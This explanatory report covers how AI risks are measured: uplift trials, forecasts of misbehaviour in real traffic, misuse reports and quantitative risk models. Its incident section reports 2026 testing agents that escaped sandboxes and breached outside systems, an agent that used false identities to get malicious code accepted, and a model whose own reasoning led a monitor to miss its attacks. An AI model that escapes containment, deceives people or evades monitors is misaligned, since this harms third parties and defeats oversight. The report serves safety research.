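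The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

METR's benchmark would have suggested a speedup. OpenAI's o3, which came out during the trial, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours, though the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Both findings can be correct. Suppose a task takes an expert 60 minutes, a model gets it right half the time, and prompting the model and checking its work takes 35 minutes. If the expert redoes the failures, the average time with AI is 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon would slow the expert down. Checking may take even longer in a mature project with high standards that no automatic scorer applies.

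The slowdown did not last, but AI's current effect on programmers' speed is hard to measure. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that for ten programmers from the original trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because the programmers had become unwilling to work without AI.

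Some people declined to join METR's trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain in speed is likely to be larger than the measured one. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

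Other kinds of evidence suggest larger gains but are weaker. In another survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) calls this survey a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Its result is hard to take at face value because METR (2025) concluded from the first trial that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate that AI has more than doubled their research output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

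Biology trials may run into the same difficulty. In Active Site's trial, the firewall blocked AI tools, and only 4 of the 76 controls reported using any. But as people come to rely on AI for ordinary problems, fewer volunteers will agree to work without it for eight weeks, and those who do may not be typical.

### Trials by AI companies

AI companies have run their own trials before releasing models, usually with fewer people and without a laboratory. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

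*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, tabulates the results of such trials. It gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. A ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A rise from 10% to 25% of the required steps and a rise from 35% to 89% both give a ratio of about 2.5, but only the second comes close to a complete plan. The table also lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

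More recent trials have assessed only written plans. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. The new model was more useful, but a count of errors doesn't show how many a user would find and correct in the lab.

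Another developer, Reflection, changed the control condition by giving the control group an existing model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam, which Reflection was about to release, or the existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that the trial covered only one pathogen and left out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

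Comparing a new model with an existing one estimates how much risk the release adds, which is what a company deciding on the release wants to know, but it can't show how much risk AI poses in total. If each of five successive models raised the success rate by 20% over the one before, small trials of each would probably find no significant difference, even though the rate with the fifth model would be about 2.5 times the rate before the first. Adding a third group with only internet access would show the accumulated rise, but the trial would need more participants.

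### Experts, newer models and unskilled users

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study, because people with training are closer to being able to build a weapon and would get there first with AI's help. Anthropic's assessments have already shifted towards people with training. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It is still unclear whether those models can replace or greatly accelerate expert researchers. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to expand its trials with people and commission independent assessments.

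The objection is a good reason to add trials of experts, but novices still matter because there are so many more of them. Experts would succeed more often without AI, so a trial of an established procedure could need fewer people, but experts are harder to recruit. METR (2026), in a post by one of the Active Site trial's co-authors, adds that success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new, and that research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Trials of biologists have so far tested what they can plan, so nobody yet knows whether experts also lose much of AI's benefit when they move from planning to lab work.

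Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and participants had GPT-5 for less than three weeks at the end. The results appeared six months after the final session. The trial is therefore an out-of-date estimate of what the best models can do now.

The trial's control group will stay useful for longer, because it provides a first estimate of how often novices succeed without AI. Researchers can also put the recorded questions to newer models to check whether the advice has improved, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, but this can't show how people would have acted on the better advice. The METR post proposes running new trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million that the post gives for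 benchmarks. The main shortage is of people who can run such trials, since Active Site's took a team of four more than a year. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial gives a bad result, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

Poor use of the models is a more difficult problem. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and some hardly used AI at all. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, by 61% to 42% on one benchmark. A determined attacker might put far more effort into learning how to get good answers than a paid volunteer with four hours of training.

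If the aim is to predict what ordinary novices will achieve, the estimate should include the effect of their poor use of AI. Active Site's participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that practice wouldn't help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. A better test would randomly assign participants to extensive training, a tool built by specialists, or an ordinary chatbot. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show how much of the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results comes from the users.

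All three objections imply that the trial underestimates the danger, but parts of its design tend to make it overestimate it. The trial removed obstacles that a criminal would face, as do the simulations that the Frontier Model Forum discusses. Participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the results that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. The METR post acknowledges that it is unknown whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the world.

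### Persuasion

Trials of persuasion concern a different risk, that AI could shift political opinion on a large scale. Hong and colleagues list political persuasion among the subjects where randomised trials have often produced results that benchmarks would not have suggested. Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than help with a weapon, because volunteers can discuss a real political question with a model and researchers can then compare their opinions with those of a control group.

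The conversations are short and take place online, so large samples are practical. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average shift of two points with 80% power takes about 2,450 people per group, more than any biology laboratory could accommodate. External validity remains a problem because paid participants read the model's messages to the end, whereas voters can close the window, hear the opposing case the next day, or forget the conversation before the election.

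## What happened after tests and releases

Benchmarks, propensity tests and uplift trials all imply forecasts of how much harm a model will cause. For ordinary faults, such as invented facts, developers have begun to check these forecasts against real use. For severe harms, the evidence is mostly incident reports. Several of the most serious reports in 2026 concerned models that attacked outside systems while still being tested.

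### What a test of prediction needs

A test of predictive validity needs a dated prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, an observed outcome, the number of uses in which that outcome could have occurred, and a record of the safeguards in place. For example, a developer might predict in March that a new model will help with fraud in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. If reviewers check a random sample of a million conversations by June and find 40 cases, the prediction was correct. No count could refute a prediction that the risk was "low". If the developer had learned of the 40 cases through complaints, it could not have calculated a rate, because it would not have known how many conversations they came from.

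Safeguards are the hardest part to account for. Let *N* be the number of uses, *q* the share that would lead to harm without safeguards, and *e* the share of those harms that safeguards prevent. The expected number of harmful outcomes is

*N* × *q* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose two models are each used ten million times. Model A would cause harm in one use in 10,000, but a filter stops 99.9% of those cases. Model B has no filter and would cause harm in one use in ten million. Each produces about one harmful outcome, so the incident counts give no reason to think A is more dangerous. If attackers then learn to evade the filter and it stops only 90% of cases, A would produce about 100 harmful outcomes over the same number of uses, while B would still produce about one.

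Logs of blocked requests help tell the two apart if someone checks how many of those requests were dangerous. Another way is to turn the safeguards off and see what happens, as testers do when they measure a capability.

### Forecasts of behaviour in real traffic

OpenAI's simulated deployments, which replay old conversations with a new model, meet most of these conditions. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions before seeing the results. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that, for kinds of bad behaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Challenging prompts, which testers choose to provoke bad behaviour, predicted it correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. OpenAI now runs the simulations alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

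Outsiders can't repeat this, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, and another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. They then compared the rates with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic, with the same safeguards active in both cases.

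The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A predicted rate of 0.1% could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, the predictions are accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to show that a model meets a numerical limit.

For six categories related to agents, such as misrepresenting how much work the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, given how many predictions fell within a factor of 11. But poor results for agents are to be expected from WildChat, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

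Both studies test whether one rate of graded replies predicts another. They don't measure resulting harm, such as whether anyone lost money after a reply that a grader marked as helping a fraudster. They also can't measure events much rarer than one in 100,000 conversations.

### What misuse reports count

Developers' misuse reports come closer to documenting actual harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. It cannot include misuse the company failed to detect. A higher number of cases in next year's report could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection.

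In an earlier espionage campaign, in September 2025, hackers used Claude Code against 30 organisations. CircleID reported that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded and that 80–90% of the execution ran without direct human control. This is good evidence that a model of that period could do most of the work in such a campaign. It doesn't show how common these campaigns are, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. It also doesn't show how much AI added to what the hackers could do, since they might have broken into as many organisations without it.

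Ecologists compare two separate counts to estimate how many animals they have missed, and the same method could be used to estimate how many campaigns go undetected. Suppose a developer detects 40 campaigns, security firms detect 25 on their own, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer has found 10 of the firms' 25, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all campaigns, the total is about 100. This estimate assumes that being on one list makes a campaign no more likely to be on the other. But developers and security firms both tend to miss well-hidden campaigns, so the true total would probably be higher.

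### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. Agents running on these models escaped this environment, searched online for the answers, and between 11 and 13 July compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

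An outside investigation raised the estimated number of agents that had directly attacked Hugging Face from one or two to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Almost all their data came from one week in July, as Redwood Research notes, so the figure leaves out what agents did before and after.

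A fault in the test contributed to the breach. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Broken tasks had only lowered the scores in the joint exercise on Intercode, but here they gave capable agents a reason to look for a way around the test.

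OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A fourth case, from January, was found in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, and Anthropic announced it in September.

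In *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an incident of its own in which agents that were deliberately given internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent created false identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
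| Claude model enters a third party's system | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | from April | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July |
| Agents target real people in an AISI test | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July |

These events date back to January, but their disclosures clustered at the end of July, in large part because people had started looking for them.

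Incident databases have the same bias. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a 1 September entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists three affected organisations and places the events between April and July. The entry matched what was known outside Anthropic at the time, but eight days later it was incomplete. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions either, so the count would have been zero without the company's search.

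Outsiders sometimes find what a developer hasn't disclosed. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents had been sharing answers there during a research task. OpenAI confirmed the episode and acknowledged that the field has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misalignment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and how they changed their risk assessments.

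Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a single rate. Anthropic first found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or one in 23,500. After the fourth case, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, for a total of seven runs, or one in 69 million. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds, or about one in five. Most of Anthropic's transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI's runs combined a hard task with an open connection.

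AISI's figure is the most useful of these because the runs resemble one another, but it is imprecise. Treating the 43 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%, but they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### What earlier assessments had said

A few months before the breach, METR had examined the risk of rogue deployment, in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or control. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR found a small risk from AI companies' internal agents in February and March 2026. The July breach doesn't refute that finding, because the assessment covered earlier months and a small risk sometimes materialises. But the summary gives no probability, so the finding can't be scored against what happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,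 Cotra (2026) similarly considers developers' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

Anthropic's tests had found milder forms of these faults. Its earlier reports described models that rationalized convenient conclusions and took reckless steps to finish a task. But in its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

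Anthropic also discounted a weak warning from its tests. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was given practice in accepting failure on impossible tasks. The version without that practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. On a test of biased reasoning built after the incidents, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, while a version with a wider range of training in accepting failure averaged 2.8.

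On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the improvised message board. The staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

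AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Developers had built much of their risk assessment around the decision to release a model. Hobbhahn, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests.

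Anthropic also revised its account of its own incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models' outputs expressed a belief that the targets were simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In these reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

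The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was a real company. In July, Anthropic cautiously interpreted this as consistent with newer models behaving better. That evidence weakened when Anthropic reran the moment many times and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

Anthropic has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A test designed around known failures should detect them, so the result for Mythos 5 is only weak evidence that the test will predict new ones. All the models that took harmful actions correctly described something in the situation as fake.

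A companion test of attempts to break out of a sandbox shows how hard the results are to check. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer, with 59%, but its chart gives 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not involved in any of the four incidents. The test may be wrong about Sonnet 4.6, or the model may never have had an open connection and an unreachable target at the same time. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a count of such opportunities.

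### Common harms, rare catastrophes and near misses

Forecasters can quickly check and correct their predictions about frequent harms. If a model helps with fraud in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of a million conversations will contain about 100 cases, and the estimated rate will usually be within 20% of the true rate. Forecasters can test a new prediction with each release. Estimating the rate of actual losses would require bank or police records that identify the model used, but the losses happen often enough to count.

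Estimates of rare catastrophes can't be corrected in this way. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe in a given year at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 330 independent years of model use without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1. Several models could accumulate those years in parallel, but they face the same attackers and have similar safeguards, so their years aren't independent.

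Near misses provide more data than catastrophes because they happen more often. The rate of catastrophes equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss ends in catastrophe. A good log can supply the rate of near misses, but the chance of escalation is much harder to estimate. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, but a single refusal is statistically compatible with any acceptance rate up to 95%. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

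The rate of near misses also depends on the set-up. These tests ran without the filters that protect released products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is a reason not to apply AISI's figure of one in five to ordinary use, but it is less reassuring about research inside the companies, where such protections are often absent.

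Near misses are more useful for finding ways a safeguard can fail, including ways that a count of successful attacks would not reveal. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

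In hindsight, the events of May to July at OpenAI form a clear sequence, from a failed attempt to reach the internet to control of an internal service. But a forecaster also needs to know how many similar sequences ended without a breach. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, and that METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers. A full log could show which warnings matter, because researchers could compare the signals that preceded breaches with the far larger number that didn't.

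This approach suits hacking because agents leave transcripts and network records. Someone preparing a biological attack with a model's help may leave only a few ordinary-looking conversations. If the attempt fails in a private laboratory, others may never learn that it was a near miss.

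## Risk models and expert estimates

A catastrophe that has never happened offers no past cases from which to calculate its probability, so assessors who need one estimate each step of a risk model and combine the results. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that these estimates can be measured quantities, verbal categories, or categories with numbers attached.

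### How engineers estimated the risk of a reactor accident

Nuclear engineers combine diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works.

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, cooling fails in about 0.0011 of cases, eleven times as often. In the event tree, this probability is multiplied by those of the other events in the accident. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the containment building leaks in one of every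 ten accidents without cooling, radiation escapes about once in nine million years. An engineer who overlooked the shared power supply would have calculated a rate of once in 100 million years.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both diagrams, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but judged the study's error bounds "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

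Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. The study had identified both kinds of event as important sources of risk. It was more useful for finding weaknesses in reactors than for estimating how often one would fail.

### Failures that nobody can list

Fault and event trees work only if analysts can say in advance how a system might fail. Engineers can come close to doing this for a reactor, which has a known set of parts and one purpose. Jackson and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI doesn't meet this condition, because models work in open-ended settings, their errors can look like correct answers, and nobody can fully trace how they reach a decision.

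An analyst who leaves a branch out of a tree in effect gives it a probability of zero. Few analysts, for example, would have included the route by which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. Many organisations don't try to draw such a tree. Ziosi and colleagues found that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

One response is to search for hazards more systematically. The workshop paper describes a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that takes assessors through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, assessors ask how it could lead to harm and place the risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. A systematic search makes omissions less likely, but it can't show that the list of hazards is complete.

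Another response is to model a few important scenarios and treat their total risk as a minimum. Workshop participants thought many current methods effectively do this. A defender can use a minimum to choose between two safeguards or to show that a risk is too high, but not to show that a model is safe, because the scenarios left out might be the worst ones.

### Scenario-based risk estimation

The workshop paper compares two leading proposals for AI. The first comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

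1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
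5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together.

The output is a range of possible annual losses. It supports claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". The risk model's builders could then check it against records of actual losses. If it predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses stayed flat, they would know that something was wrong. For now, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, there is too little data linking real harm to AI to do much of this checking.

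### Which estimate matters most

A simple example shows how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year at an attack with four steps, and experts put the chance of getting past each step, given success at the one before, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected number of successes a year then lies between

20 × 0.1⁴ = 0.002 and 20 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25.

The chance of at least one success in a year is between 0.2% and 72%. Even if every expert were right about every step, a decision-maker would not know whether to expect a successful attack next year or once in several centuries.

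The top of the range is 625 times the bottom, and each step contributes an equal factor of five. Even if a benchmark fixed one step at exactly 0.3, the range would still run from 0.006 to 0.75, a factor of 125.

If the number of attempts is unknown and could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the whole range becomes 100 times wider, growing to a factor of 62,500. A perfect benchmark for one step would cut this to 12,500, whereas learning the number of attempts would cut it to 625. In that case, an assessor would gain more from police records and security firms' data than from another test of the model.

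The result reaches either end of the original range only if all four steps are at the same extreme. How likely that is depends on whether the errors in the four estimates are related. Suppose each step's chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If the four are independent, 90% of the results lie between about 0.011 and 0.23, a factor of roughly 20. If they rise and fall together, 90% lie between about 0.003 and 0.9, a factor of more than 300.

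The second assumption is often more realistic for AI, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Yet Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. As with the shared power supply, ignoring the connections makes the results look more certain than they are. Modelling them takes more work, because somebody has to estimate how strongly each pair of inputs is related, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

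### A published model of ransomware

SaferAI and its partners applied their method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The most fully documented model in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, concerns groups of about ten criminals who use ransomware against firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI:

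| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

They also estimated the chance of success at each technical step. For example, they gave attackers who were already inside a network a 90% chance of collecting the data they wanted, partly because only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

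The number of groups has the widest range in the table and rests on a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 80 of the 200 attack firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten of the 32 break in through a software vulnerability. The figure of 700 is largely extrapolated from one gang, LockBit, which had 193 affiliates at its peak. The data on attempts were no better, as one source implied that each criminal made 160,000 attempts a year, perhaps because it counted every scan or email.

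The baseline passes a rough check. It implies that these groups collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. But this check can't detect errors that cancel out. For example, doubling the number of attempts and halving the success rate would leave the total unchanged, though a defender would want to know which figures were correct.

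Murray and colleagues then modeled attackers using AI at the level of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and a version of OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. The 90% range for annual losses was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. For an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million.

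The $103 million can't be compared directly with the nearly identical figure without AI, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, they found that AI of that period raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios.

In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. One reason was that the estimators thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty, which a small example can show. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the average as

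(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the lowest, most likely and highest values are 1, 10 and 100, the average is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 20, the average drops to 10.8, and the risk appears to halve. Murray and colleagues could find this effect because they had recorded every input.

The links between benchmarks and crime are the weakest part of the risk model. For instance, it uses Cybench scores to estimate success in extorting a ransom, because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography and no better benchmark was available. The risk model also assumes that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

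### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

The second proposal starts from the decision a risk estimate is meant to inform. Safety frameworks commonly say that a developer will act when a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that people can interpret such words as they like. A few developers have used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at which a model doubles an attacker's productivity, but later dropped it.

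Jackson and colleagues want to express thresholds as probabilities that analysts calculate with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables, such as how convincing a model's phishing messages are and how many attacks succeed. Each variable has a set of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Analysts break a threshold down into variables, draw the arrows, and fill in the probabilities from benchmarks, red-teaming, reports on criminal activity and expert opinion. When new evidence arrives, they update the whole network. The output is a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which would do most to push the risk over the threshold.

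Here is an invented case with two variables. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, they see a 40% chance that phishing will cross the threshold, and otherwise 10%. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. The model then passes a red-teaming test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and weaker ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

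(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the probability of crossing the threshold rises to about 30%. Now suppose the model passes a second test with nearly the same questions. An analyst who treated this as independent evidence would raise the figure again, to 37%, although the second test had revealed almost nothing new.

Larger networks need far more probabilities. A variable with four possible states that depends on four others, each also with four states, needs 256 separate sets of probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

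Jackson and colleagues suggest validating a network with tests adapted from psychology. Researchers would ask whether the arrows match known attack sequences, whether experts find the network plausible, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether its results agree with other measures, such as red-teaming. The last check provides little validation if the analysts used the same red-teaming results as inputs.

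The most demanding test is whether the network would have predicted a real incident from earlier data alone. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the 2025 espionage campaign that involved Claude Code. The test would be fair only if the network had been completed before the campaign became public, because anyone who builds one afterwards knows which variables mattered. One incident would also provide little evidence about whether the probabilities were right.

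The two proposals overlap, since SaferAI's researchers also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks. The main difference is that the scenario method estimates how much damage a type of attack will cause, while the threshold method estimates whether risk has passed a point where someone should act. Workshop participants expected the field to need several models, as climate science does. Two models might give different estimates of total damage but predict that the same safeguard would prevent the most, and that agreement would be useful.

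### How experts supply the numbers

Both methods depend on expert elicitation, a structured way of turning expert judgements into numbers. For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and privately gave a second set of estimates. Each expert had to make 50 such judgements, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, for one of nine scenarios.

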